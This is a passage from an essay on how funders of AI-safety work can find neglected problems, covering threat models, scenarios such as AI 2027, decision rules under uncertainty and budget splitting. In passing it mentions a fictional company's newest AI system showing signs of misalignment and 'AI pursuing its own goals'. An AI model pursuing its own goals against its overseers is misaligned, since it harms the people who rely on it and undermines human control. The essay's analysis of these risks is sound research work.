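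The funder can then compare how long the intervention takes to prepare with how much time the scenario would allow. Suppose drafting and testing the procedure takes 18 months, and governments can keep a halt in place for six months. If work starts only after the accident, the procedure would be ready a year too late. A small grant now could pay lawyers and safety testers to write a draft and test it on past incidents. If the same work would take only two weeks, the funder could reasonably wait.

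Before making the grant, the funder should check this gap as it would check an empty cell on a map. For example, regulators who decide when grounded aircraft can fly again may have a procedure that others could adapt. The idea must also be useful if the scenario changes. A procedure that only the American and Chinese governments could use would be much less valuable than one that a single company could also apply to its own pause.

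### Threat models and theories of victory

A funder can also work from a threat model, which describes the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a group must steal a powerful model, remove its safeguards and use it to make a weapon. If each step has a 50% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the plan has a 12.5% chance of success. Halving the chance of any one step halves the total, so the step that the fewest people are working to prevent may be the cheapest to make harder.

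Katzke sorts threat models into four groups: intentional misuse, accidental failures of complex systems, structural pressure from competition, and "agential" threats from misaligned AI systems. Many discussions cover only the last group. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead reviewed published scenarios in which human decisions cause the catastrophe, such as an extinction-level war fought with AI systems that obey their users. A funder can compare its own list of scenarios with a collection like this to check whether it has missed any.

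Threat models are hard to use. Katzke notes that researchers don't know which ones are both plausible and existential. Smaller disasters matter too, because widespread misinformation could weaken the response to a later threat, while an accident could serve as a warning and improve it. Even a strategy that minimised existential risk from AI might not be the best overall, because it might forgo AI's help in preventing other catastrophes or ignore the interests of AI systems that can suffer.

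A theory of victory, the kind of plan that Rethink Priorities asked its respondents for, starts from a safe end state. Katzke argues that designing a strategy to reach one outcome is easier than designing one to avoid many, and that much less work exists on theories of victory than on threat models. Possible end states include an international body that stops unsafe development, or leading AI companies that agree to put safety first. Katzke proposes three tests for a good theory:

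- **Plausibility:** it could really happen.
- **Guidance for action:** it tells people what to do. "Alignment turns out to be much easier than expected" fails this test because it is a hope, and it wouldn't prevent misuse anyway.
- **Sustainability:** the risk continues to fall over time.

The last test follows from how risk accumulates. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year gives a total chance of about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth every year, the total never exceeds about 18%.

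A funder finds gaps by imagining an end state and working backwards to what it would require. For example, a permanent international ban on training AI above a certain level would require governments to monitor large computing centres, which several groups might already be studying. But as algorithms improve, training a dangerous model takes less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, the legal limit would have to be about 1,000 times lower after ten years, and eventually governments might have to control personal computers. A funder could ask whether anyone has a plan for enforcing the ban in its tenth year as well as its first.

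One objection is that societies cannot eliminate a risk, so they should manage dangers continuously instead of planning for victory. The main reply is that, as the arithmetic above shows, a small yearly risk becomes a large one over time if it never falls. But the most sustainable plan may also be the hardest to achieve, and Katzke accepts that people may first need an easier one that buys time.

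I think the more serious problem for a funder is commitment to a single end state.

A funder that supports only a ban will notice what the ban lacks, but may overlook defensive technology that would matter if the ban failed. Theories of how to reduce AI risk can also conflict. A powerful agency that enforces limits on AI could prevent a race, but it would also concentrate power in a way that other funders are trying to prevent. Writing out several theories side by side makes such conflicts easier to see before funders commit money.

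In *AI Clarity*, Bullock, Katzke and colleagues (2024) describe how their research group, Convergence Analysis, planned to combine these tools. Partly to improve funding decisions, the group would collect scenarios, identify those that end in catastrophe or safety, and look for moments when action could change the outcome. They also acknowledge that detailed scenarios could show careless developers a faster route to advanced AI or attract investment to it, so the group planned to restrict sensitive details.

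### Several futures, one story or a game

Comparing contrasting futures shows which needs depend on a particular assumption. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many lead it. The centre assigned no probabilities because it wanted policymakers to take every scenario seriously.

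The scenario that looks least alarming may be the most useful for finding gaps. In "Plateau", AI progress slows by late 2026. In one ending, a company releases a capable model for anyone to download, and outsiders remove its safeguards in December 2027. Hackers use it to overwhelm retailers, delivery networks and local governments, and small companies have to buy protection from AI developers. A funder that prepared only for very rapid progress might miss small organisations' need for affordable defences. OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence may meet part of that need if small companies can benefit from it.

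Scenarios that contrast different futures have to leave out detail. The centre omitted most changes within particular industries, and its content stops in April 2025. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but outside experts suggested it could become a long standoff, so the final version includes both endings.

A single detailed story can show exactly where a response would fail, while a broad scenario might describe the problem only as "weak oversight". The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company that automates AI research, loses a model to Chinese spies and then finds signs that its newest system is misaligned. A small committee must decide whether to slow down, and the story has a different ending for each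 choice. A reader can ask who would sit on that committee, what evidence they would see and whether any law gives outsiders a say.

But every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. A story with six steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, has about a 12% chance overall. A funder should look for needs that remain when the story's dates, company or country change. The committee's lack of clear rules would matter in many stories, while a plan for one particular theft might not.

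In a tabletop exercise, people play the decision-makers and respond to events as they unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports lessons from Intelligence Rising, in which players represent states and AI companies racing to develop radically transformative AI. The game's three lead facilitators drew on games between September 2020 and July 2024 and concluded that AI could destabilise the world even before it becomes radically transformative, and that a few actors have most of the power to steer its development.

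A game can also reveal practical gaps. For example, one player may announce that the government will inspect a company, and another may ask which agency has qualified inspectors. Someone writing a scenario alone could easily miss that question. Avin (2024) considers role-plays and similar exercises perhaps the most promising tools for exploring AI futures, if they are realistic, bring different subjects together and use data. But players can only do what the rules and their own knowledge allow, so a funder should invite people who have held the roles being played.

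Smaller exercises take less time. In HAIWIRE, players draw a random AI incident and then respond to a series of complications. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version in which a language model replaces the human players. A simulated game takes less than a minute, while a small group of people needs 20 minutes or more. A funder could run hundreds of simulated games to find incidents that produce weak responses, then give the most interesting ones to people. The model's answers may sound sensible but be impractical, so they are only a source of ideas.

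These exercises had overlapping contributors, as the expert surveys did, so they aren't independent of one another. The 20 experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations included Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, and two people who had worked at Convergence Analysis.

### Does scenario planning improve judgement?

Many organisations use scenario planning, but researchers have tested it very little. Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on how it affects managers' judgement, all with students. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students who used scenarios became more confident than a control group. In 2013 Meissner and Wulf reported that scenarios made students less sensitive to how a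 choice was worded and more satisfied with the quality of their decisions.

Phadnis's team then ran three workshops with experts who were advising American transport agencies on investments for the next 30 years. Participants judged the investments before seeing any scenario, again after studying one scenario in a group, and a final time after hearing from the groups that had studied other scenarios.

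Many people changed their minds, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements changed between the first and final questionnaires. At an ocean port, 69% of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

Studying a single scenario tended to shift the port experts' opinions in favour of investments that were useful in it and against those that were wasteful. When experts changed their judgement of a useful investment, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. For wasteful investments, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain at the start were much less likely to change their minds. If grantmakers respond in the same way, staff who all read *AI 2027* may come to favour projects that suit its very fast timeline, although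 the most confident among them may not change their minds at all.

Studying several scenarios made experts more willing to keep their options open. In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure:

| Choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1: specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Option 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
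| Option 4: money for the type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of ordinary discussion might have had the same effect. Some answers would probably have changed anyway when people saw the same questions twice. The statistical tests for the third workshop treated 351 choices by 27 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The study measured whether experts changed their minds, and couldn't show whether their new opinions were better.

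For a funder looking for gaps, the main limitation is that the experts judged a list of investments the agencies had already chosen. The workshops therefore couldn't test whether scenarios help people think of investments missing from the list. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, an article by the same team in MIT Sloan Management Review, calls evidence of the method's effect on executives' judgement "almost nonexistent".

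Scenarios can also distort probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered possible futures for Canada and Japan. After imagining these futures in detail, the experts tended to rate too many of them as likely, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

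For example, a funder might give three mutually exclusive futures chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. After a vivid workshop, the estimates might rise to 60%, 45% and 35%, a total of 140%. Scaling them back to a total of 100% gives 43%, 32% and 25%, so the workshop has still changed their relative probabilities. The funder can reduce this problem by recording its probabilities before the workshop and requiring a reason for any later change.

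None of these experiments concerned AI. The people who ran Intelligence Rising drew its lessons without a comparison group. A funder could run a better test fairly cheaply by randomly assigning grantmakers to either a scenario workshop or an ordinary discussion of the same length, then asking each group to list missing interventions. Specialists who didn't know which group had listed each gap could check how many were real and new.

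## How can a funder choose when no one trusts the probabilities?

Scenario planning can give a funder several plausible futures and a list of projects, but it still has to choose between them without agreed odds. Suppose it can afford one of three programmes. Programme A develops emergency controls for AI systems that automate AI research, which are useful only if progress is very fast. Programme B trains safety researchers, who are useful unless progress stalls. Programme C protects hospital computers, which does a little good in any future. The payoffs are in invented units of good:

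| | Fast progress | Gradual progress | Plateau | Expected value | Largest regret | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0 | **54** | 50 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 15 | 43 | **40** | 15 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70 | **20** |

The expected values assume a 60% chance of fast progress and a 20% chance of each of the other futures. For example, B's expected value is 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 15 = 43. A funder who maximises expected value chooses A.

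An option's regret in a given future is how much less it yields than the best option in that future. If progress is gradual, A yields nothing and the best option, B, yields 50, so A's regret is 50. A funder who wants to minimize the largest possible regret chooses B. A funder who compares only worst outcomes chooses C. Neither rule uses probabilities.

A funder often doesn't need an exact probability. If the chance of a plateau is 20%, B has an expected value of 43 however the remaining 80% is divided, because it is worth 50 in both of the other futures. A's expected value is 90 times the chance of fast progress, so B is the better choice when that chance is below 43/90, or about 48%. Two colleagues who put the chance at 55% and 75% don't need to resolve their disagreement, since both should choose A. They would need to if their estimates were 40% and 60%, because the first colleague should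 then choose B.

### The cost of caution

Choosing by worst outcomes can mean giving up a great deal. If B yielded 19 in a plateau instead of 15, the rule would still favour C, and the funder would give up 30 units in each of the other two futures to gain one unit in a plateau. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models economists use to study climate policy, describes the rule as often too conservative.

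The Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. In this example, a funder that gives the best outcome a weight below about 14% chooses C. Between 14% and 27% it chooses B, and above 27% it chooses A. The weight expresses the funder's optimism, and the evidence does not determine it.

A funder can also use probabilities where it trusts them and regret elsewhere. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes this approach to climate policy. It averages over uncertain numbers within each version of a climate-economy model, but gives no probabilities to the versions themselves. It then ranks policies by their largest regret across the versions. This favoured faster emissions cuts, so choosing a robust policy doesn't always mean doing less. A funder of AI safety work could calculate expected values separately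 under the assumptions of worried experts and of sceptics, then look for a grant that neither group would greatly regret.

### Testing a plan until it fails

All these rules need a finished list of options. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000, is mainly a way to improve the list. It grew out of arguments at RAND over whether combat simulations were any use when nobody trusted their predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps:

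1. The people making the decision propose a plan and agree what would count as success.
2. Analysts simulate the plan in a large number of plausible futures.
3. They look for conditions that the futures in which it fails have in common.
4. The decision-makers weigh up ways to fix those weaknesses, revise the plan and test it again.

In an early study, David Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, use this study to explain the method. Robalino and Lempert built a model in which many simulated producers choose between energy technologies and learn from one another. They used a search algorithm to select 1,611 varied sets of assumptions consistent with existing data, then ran each policy under these assumptions and measured its regret.

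The combined policy was better than a tax alone if climate damage was likely to be high and markets were likely to be slow to adopt good technology. Robalino and Lempert charted the result with one of these probabilities on each axis. Readers could find their own beliefs on the chart and see which policy those beliefs supported. The pair then searched for futures outside the original set that would overturn the conclusion, and found none.

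A foundation could try a small version of this without a computer model. Suppose it plans to spend $20 million on independent testing of AI models. It considers three speeds of AI progress and three yes-or-no questions: whether companies give testers access, whether governments act on the results, and whether anyone can download the leading models. Together these make 24 possible futures. Staff judge that the plan would fail in ten of them, and companies refuse access in nine of those ten. Access is the plan's main weakness, so the foundation moves $3 million to lawyers who can draft access rules for regulators. Staff then repeat the exercise and judge that the revised plan would fail in only four futures.

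The 24 futures aren't equally likely, so the fall from ten to four doesn't mean that the risk of failure has dropped from 42% to 17%. But it does reveal that access for testers is a gap someone should be working to fill. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives a similar example about flood walls, in which a first round of analysis may suggest designs nobody had considered. For a funder looking for neglected work, the method's greatest attraction is that it can suggest new options, whereas a decision rule applied to a fixed list can only choose from that list.

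The method also allows people to agree on a plan without agreeing on how the world works. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that this could repair "fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public. But the method depends on a model. Robalino and Lempert could use decades of economic data to model carbon taxes. A model of how governments would respond to an AI catastrophe would consist mostly of guesses, and running it in thousands of futures wouldn't make the guesses any better. A full analysis is also too expensive for many organisations, let alone a foundation with two staff members.

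### Plans that change course

Robalino and Lempert's policies also included rules for changing them. The subsidy ended once a technology reached a certain market share, or if the technology failed to reach a minimum share after a set number of years. The carbon tax returned to its starting level in a recession. An adaptive plan like this sets out what to do now, what to watch, and what to do if a warning sign appears.

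Planners can choose the warning signs by listing the assumptions the plan needs to succeed and asking which could fail during its lifetime. A five-year training programme for safety researchers might assume that humans will still do most safety research in year five. The funder could watch for evidence against this and keep part of the budget in reserve. It could also make the assumption safer, for instance by teaching researchers to supervise AI systems that do the research.

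The payoff table shows how much flexibility can be worth. Suppose the funder spends half its money now, learns which future it is in, and then spends the other half on the best programme for that future. Payoffs are in proportion to spending, and waiting does no harm:

| First half spent on | Fast progress | Gradual progress | Plateau | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 25 | 10 | 61 | 25 |
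| B | 70 | 50 | 17.5 | 55.5 | 20 |
| C | 55 | 35 | 20 | 44 | 35 |

Every plan has a higher expected value and a lower maximum regret than its fixed version. Where to start also matters less, because A's lead over B falls from 11 units to 5.5. But the reserve is useful only if the money can still achieve something later. Starting with A and keeping a reserve is better on average than spending everything on A at once only if the delayed grants lose less than about a fifth of their value. They could easily lose more if AI progress is very fast.

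Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete, observable triggers, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume advanced AI is far away. A funder would also have to decide whose measurement counts, since two companies could define "automated" differently and disagree about whether AI has reached the second threshold.

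Staff may also ignore triggers. A programme officer who has spent three years building a field has an incentive to judge the warning sign ambiguous. The funder can make this harder by writing down the response as well as the trigger, for example that the programme will receive no new multi-year grants until someone outside it has reviewed its assumptions. The funder should also consider the effects of a false alarm. A trigger that goes off too easily could close a useful programme, and grantees can't hire good people if their income depends on the latest test result.

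### Good enough in most futures

Some planners go further and say that a funder shouldn't try to find the best option when uncertainty is deep. They recommend robust satisficing, in which the funder decides what outcome would be good enough and chooses the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) argue in *What Makes A Good Decision?* that trying to find the best option in such conditions can be a form of self-deception.

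Which option looks best depends largely on the threshold. In the original table, if a good enough outcome is 40 units, B succeeds in two futures, A in one and C in none. If the threshold is 20, C succeeds in all three and B in only two. If it is above 50, only A succeeds in any future. A funder should therefore set the threshold before it sees the options, so that it can't choose one to suit an option it already favours.

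Mogensen and Thorstad apply the idea to probabilities as well as futures. They imagine a committee in which each member holds one of the probability estimates that the evidence allows. Each member votes for every option whose expected value is good enough by their estimate, and the option with the most votes wins. This resembles approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like.

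They compare it with a rule under which each member votes only for the best option. Suppose the members' estimates of the chance of fast progress are spread evenly from 0% to 80%, and every member gives a plateau a 20% chance. B is best for about 60% of them and A for 40%, so B wins. Then suppose the funder divides B into two similar training courses, each slightly better for half of B's supporters. Each course gets 30% of the vote and A wins with 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about A. Under approval voting with a threshold of 40, every member can approve both courses, so splitting B does no harm.

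This matters to funders because they could always divide a grant into several versions. It is also a reason not to measure success by regret, the measure Lempert's group usually uses. For example, the original table could include a reckless programme D that does 110 units of good if progress is fast, none if it is gradual, and 80 units of harm in a plateau. A funder using any of the three rules in the table would reject D. But adding D raises B's largest regret from 40 to 60, while A's stays at 50, so a funder who minimises regret would switch from B to A.

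Lempert's group defends judging options by regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards for passing up a better option. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer to judge options against a fixed threshold, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, yet every option would have zero regret because none would have done better.

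Robust satisficing may bring back the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. To say that an option is good enough on more estimates, the funder has to count the estimates somehow. If it gives equal weight to every chance of fast progress from 0% to 80%, the average is 40%, and an ordinary calculation at 40% gives 43 units for B and 36 for A. The committee then looks like a complicated way of assuming 40%. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that counting estimates may not be the same as giving them probabilities, because if the evidence doesn't point to any single correct estimate, the estimates aren't competing guesses at one true number. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that this reply doesn't work for counting futures, since exactly one future will happen.

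The philosopher John Broome, whom they quote, would rather keep expected value. His advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values". In the table, a funder who plays safe with B gives up 11 units on average if the chance of fast progress really is 60%, but one who trusts that estimate and chooses A gives up 16 if the chance is really 30%. Robustness is therefore a kind of insurance, which makes sense when the estimate is likely to be badly wrong and the losses from error are large, but not when the funder is merely uncomfortable with numbers.

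Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has been able to observe whether robust satisficing leads to better decisions, because the effects of these decisions unfold over very long periods. They defend the rule on the grounds that it seems reasonable, and they don't claim that approval voting is the best way to combine the votes.

### When the important possibilities are unknown

Every method so far assumes that the funder can at least list the possible futures. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term "cluelessness" for how little people know about the distant effects of their actions. Stopping a stranger to ask for directions could change whom they meet and which children are born, but there is no reason to expect the change to be for the worse, so it can't affect the decision to ask. Cluelessness becomes complex when there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear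 way to weigh them. A grant to train safety researchers might prevent an accident, but some of those researchers may go on to make AI more capable and bring the danger sooner.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that unawareness makes this much worse, because many of the consequences have never occurred to anyone in enough detail to evaluate. His argument has three premises:

- **Standard:** to prefer one action for its total effect on everyone, a person needs grounds for thinking that a fully informed version of themselves would calculate a higher expected value for it.
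- **Coarseness:** if the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such grounds.
- **Fact:** everyone's understanding of the total consequences is that coarse.

He concludes that nobody can justify preferring any action on these grounds, including work on AI risk.

DiGiovanni's earlier essay, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), replaces a single expected value with a range of them, one for each reasonable way of filling in the missing details. Suppose that with one set of details a safety grant is worth 30 units and a biosecurity grant 20, while with another the safety grant does 10 units of harm and the biosecurity grant is worth 5. Neither grant is better in both cases, so on his account a funder can't rank them. Overlapping ranges alone wouldn't prevent a ranking. If the safety grant were always 10 units ahead, the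 funder could choose it even without knowing whether it was worth 15 units or 50.

DiGiovanni sees no reason to think that unknown benefits and unknown harms balance exactly, even though they cancel out on average in the case of the stranger, because each newly discovered consequence changes what people should expect of the undiscovered ones. Founders Pledge gives the example of training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique and also made AI products more useful. This example shows how a new consideration can complicate the case for a grant. Someone who assumed that all such surprises would cancel out would have had no reason to look for it.

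Others object that people make good decisions every day with incomplete knowledge. DiGiovanni agrees, but says people can trust their judgement in everyday decisions because they understand the mechanisms involved and have succeeded consistently in similar situations. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a 2026 essay, replies that it is unclear when understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another 2026 response, accepts that unknown consequences are a serious problem, but proposes starting with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of starting, as he does, with their effect on total welfare.

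The argument is hardest to answer when a funder justifies a grant by its effect on the whole future. It is much weaker when two groups offer to build the same safety test and one has a better record. A grant to help a regulator falls between these cases. The funder may understand how the grant would help the regulator but have little idea whether stronger regulation will be good for people in a thousand years. It can still compare grants by how much they would help the regulator if it is willing to defend that as its goal.

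DiGiovanni explains that a funder's response should depend on which premise it rejects. A funder that thinks it can set aside the effects it is clueless about should probably favour problems whose results it can see fairly soon. One that trusts best guesses should take as many strange and distant considerations into account as possible. One that accepts the first two premises but thinks it can still justify some cautious steps should take them, which might include saving money until it understands more. But saving also has unknown effects. A foundation that keeps its money for ten years may find that the decisions it hoped to influence were made in the first three. A funder that accepts all three premises can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion.

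### Dividing a budget between worldviews

Funders disagree about values as well as facts. Coefficient Giving has long dealt with this through worldview diversification, giving a substantial share of its budget to each set of beliefs and values it finds plausible. One worldview may give most weight to people alive today, another to future generations and a third to animals.

An ordinary expected-value calculation would often produce a much more lopsided budget. Suppose a funder with $100 million is 60% confident in a worldview focused on people alive today and 40% confident in one focused on future generations. If returns are logarithmic, the best split is in proportion to the funder's confidence in each worldview multiplied by its stakes. With equal stakes, the two receive $60 million and $40 million. If the stakes are 100 times larger under the second worldview, the split becomes $1.5 million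 and $98.5 million. Halving the funder's confidence in the second worldview to 20% would then reduce its share only to about $96 million.

Under worldview diversification, the funder can give each worldview a share of the budget equal to its confidence in that worldview, without comparing the stakes. The budget then responds sensibly when the funder changes its mind, since a fall in confidence from 40% to 20% moves $20 million. But if the second worldview is right, the funder has spent most of its money on a problem one hundredth as large. The funder also has to decide what counts as one worldview. If every worldview got an equal share, splitting concern for the future into two slightly different philosophies would raise its share from a half to two thirds.

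Rethink Priorities has built two tools for choices of this kind, one that constructs a giving portfolio and one that simulates a parliament. In Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, each delegate represents a worldview. The user has to supply three kinds of input:

- how much each worldview cares about various things, such as which species benefit
- how well each project does on those things, including its size
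- how many delegates each worldview has.

Rethink Priorities suggests that the number of delegates can reflect how much weight different stakeholders should have. The user then chooses a method for combining the delegates' views. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* describes several, including voting, bargaining, adding up scores and following the worldview the user is most confident in.

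An invented parliament of 100 delegates shows how far the answer can move. The delegates score three projects:

| Worldview | Delegates | Hospital cyberdefence | Alignment research | AI welfare research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 45 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Future generations | 35 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| All minds that can suffer | 20 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

If the funder follows the largest group, cyberdefence gets everything. In a ranked-choice vote, AI welfare research drops out first, its 20 delegates switch to alignment research, and alignment research wins by 55 to 45. Alignment research also wins a Borda vote, in which delegates give two points to their first choice and one to their second. If the funder multiplies each group's scores by its number of delegates and adds up the results, AI welfare research wins with 2,070 points, against 820 for alignment research and 590 for cyberdefence.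 That result depends on the score of 100, because alignment research would win if that score were below 37.5.

A small change in the number of delegates can also affect the budget very differently depending on the method. If six delegates move from the first worldview to the second, a funder who follows the largest group transfers the entire budget from cyberdefence to alignment research. One who divides the money in proportion to delegates transfers only 6%. So a funder who has only a very rough estimate of their confidence in each worldview should prefer a method in which small errors in that estimate have small effects on the budget, even if another method has a better theoretical justification.

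Rethink Priorities acknowledges how much its results depend on the inputs. In one example, shrimp win under both ranked-choice and Borda voting when the parliament has to choose a single recipient category, but Rethink Priorities calls its assumptions about the probability of sentience, the animals' capacity for welfare and the size of the projects "important and contentious". Its paper *Distributing movement building resources* declines to endorse some of the model's key settings. *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*, the organization's pitch for more funding, says the test version may be too complex for donors who don't know how confident they are in each worldview, and proposes a short quiz to help them.

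For most funders, the tool is therefore more useful for finding disagreements than for setting budgets. If two trustees enter their own numbers and get different results, they can change one input at a time until the results match. They may discover that they have the same values and disagree only about whether a project would work, which they can investigate.

### Why a small funder can specialise

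The case for spreading money across worldviews or futures is much stronger for a whole field than for each funder in it. Suppose a donor thinks the field should spend 60% of its money on alignment and 40% on preventing a small group from seizing power, but the field spends 90% of its $1 billion on the first and 10% on the second. With logarithmic returns, another $1 million does about 0.6/900 units of good in the first area and 0.4/100 in the second, which is six times as much. A donor with $1 million should therefore give all of it to the second area, because such a small gift hardly changes the field's overall split. Dividing the gift 60–40 would send $600,000 to the area the donor thinks already gets too much.

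A large funder can't follow this advice indefinitely. Once the second area had received another $500 million, a dollar would do equal good in either area, and the funder should divide the rest between them. Coefficient Giving still provides more than half of the field's philanthropic money, so unlike a small donor, it has to consider the balance of the whole field.

Small donors can collectively make the same mistake as a large one. If 1,000 of them each gave $1 million to the second area without checking what the others were doing, that area would have $1.1 billion out of a total of $2 billion. Its ideal share was $800 million. Donors can avoid this by publishing their plans early or by asking an adviser what others have promised. The argument also fails if the rest of the field isn't diverse, for example because most funders get their ideas from the same few people.

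The same reasoning applies to the choice between programmes A, B and C. If every funder wants an option that does fairly well in most futures, they will all pay for something like B, and nobody will prepare for the future in which only A helps. A small funder can reasonably support a project that will probably be useless if it would matter a great deal in some plausible future and the larger funders are not funding it.

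## Did these methods find the risks that later gained attention?

A funder can only choose between risks that somebody has noticed. One way to test the methods for noticing them is to take a risk that many people now consider serious, find out who first argued that it needed more attention, and check whether an investigation, survey or map played any part.

Four risks make a useful test: misalignment, the use of AI to seize power, gradual disempowerment (the slow loss of human influence), and the moral status of digital minds (whether the interests of AI systems matter in themselves). In most cases, individuals or small groups argued that the risk mattered, and formal methods came later.

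### Misalignment, up to 2016

The case for working on misalignment came from a few people reasoning about a technology that didn't exist yet. Yudkowsky's institute shifted its focus to this risk in 2005. Open Philanthropy published its shallow investigation in 2015, after Musk had given $10 million. AI was on Open Philanthropy's list largely because people close to GiveWell already cared about it.

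The investigation's main contribution was to check the argument before Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016, so the method screened an idea that others had supplied.

Finding the risk sooner could have let funders achieve much more per dollar. In 2014 the two established institutes had about $2.2 million between them, while Coefficient alone committed $168 million in 2024, about 76 times as much. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, a dollar in 2014 achieved about 76 times as much as a dollar in 2024. Under the square-root law, which may fit new fields better, it achieved about nine times as much. Both figures would be too high if early research was as premature as Karnofsky feared.

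Misalignment is now probably the least neglected of the four, at least in funding. Coefficient has committed more than $1 billion for 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and much of that work concerns systems that don't do what people intend. Lawmakers have done less, and only ten of the 684 federal documents that Hung's team examined cover the risk well.

### Seizing power with AI

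The best case for a formal method is Open Philanthropy's shallow investigation in 2015. The organisation found a real gap in work on misuse by asking who was working on what. But the gap was broader than the risk of a seizure of power, and by May 2016 the organisation had only held initial conversations about what policy work could do.

Eight years later, people in the field were still pointing to the same gap. Around the end of February 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, spoke to more than 25 people, mostly senior managers or researchers, about the field's needs. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), he reported that the community seemed somewhat too focused on misalignment compared with misuse or concentration of power. This suggests that a funder can identify a gap early and still leave much of it open, because the staff it hires and the grants it makes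 follow its first priority. Funders may still have funded some work on these risks in the meantime.

Experts outside that community now take the risk seriously too. In the 2025 Delphi study, power centralisation ranked near the top for severity and concern. One participant said that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, so technical fixes alone are unlikely to reverse the trend. Yet Hung's team found only one federal document that covers the risk well, and Coefficient's published totals don't show how much money goes to it.

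### Gradual disempowerment

Early priorities may have made this risk harder to see. In 2016 Karnofsky gave job losses from automation lower priority, partly because he expected them to be gradual, leaving time to respond. Giving gradual problems lower priority is sensible in most cases, but it works badly if the change also weakens people's ability to respond.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made that argument in *Gradual disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, ordinary people have some power today because economies, states and cultures need their labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI can replace people in these roles, those checks may weaken without anyone planning a takeover.

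The paper developed this idea by reasoning about institutions. Formal searches have had trouble with the risk since then. Dickens left it out of his 2025 scan, and Founders Pledge's search for institutions that are failing at their jobs would miss it. In the Delphi study, one expert predicted that the loss of human agency would be "highly neglected over the next 5 years", even though those years might offer the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes. This is only one person's forecast, but there is little sign of large grants that would contradict it.

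### Digital minds

Philosophers had debated whether a machine could have moral status long before any funder considered it. Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation listed the legal and moral standing of AI systems as a concern but didn't examine it closely. By early 2024, the people Todd spoke to were discussing it a great deal. He called digital sentience the "hottest topic" among the problems that would remain if AI were aligned, but he wasn't convinced it was the most pressing of them. Robert Long and colleagues published *Taking AI welfare seriously* that November.

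Surveys and maps contributed almost nothing on AI welfare. The maps found hardly any documents that discuss it, and the Delphi study's harm scale didn't suit the topic. AI welfare has received some funding, since Macroscopic Ventures includes it among its causes, but the funder's published estimates don't separate that work from its grants on misuse and on cooperation between AI systems.

### What the surveys and maps added

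A map can hardly be the first to find a risk if its rows come from published documents. Somebody must already have written about the risk for it to have a row. The same is true of most surveys, because the organisers draw up the list. The Delphi study had a category close to each of the four risks:

| Risk | Closest category in the study | Experts who claimed relevant expertise (out of 272) | Severity ranking |
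|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | Outside the top five |
| Seizure of power | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 80 | Fourth |
| Gradual disempowerment | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 127 | Outside the top five |
| Digital minds | AI welfare and rights | 48 | Left out of the main charts |

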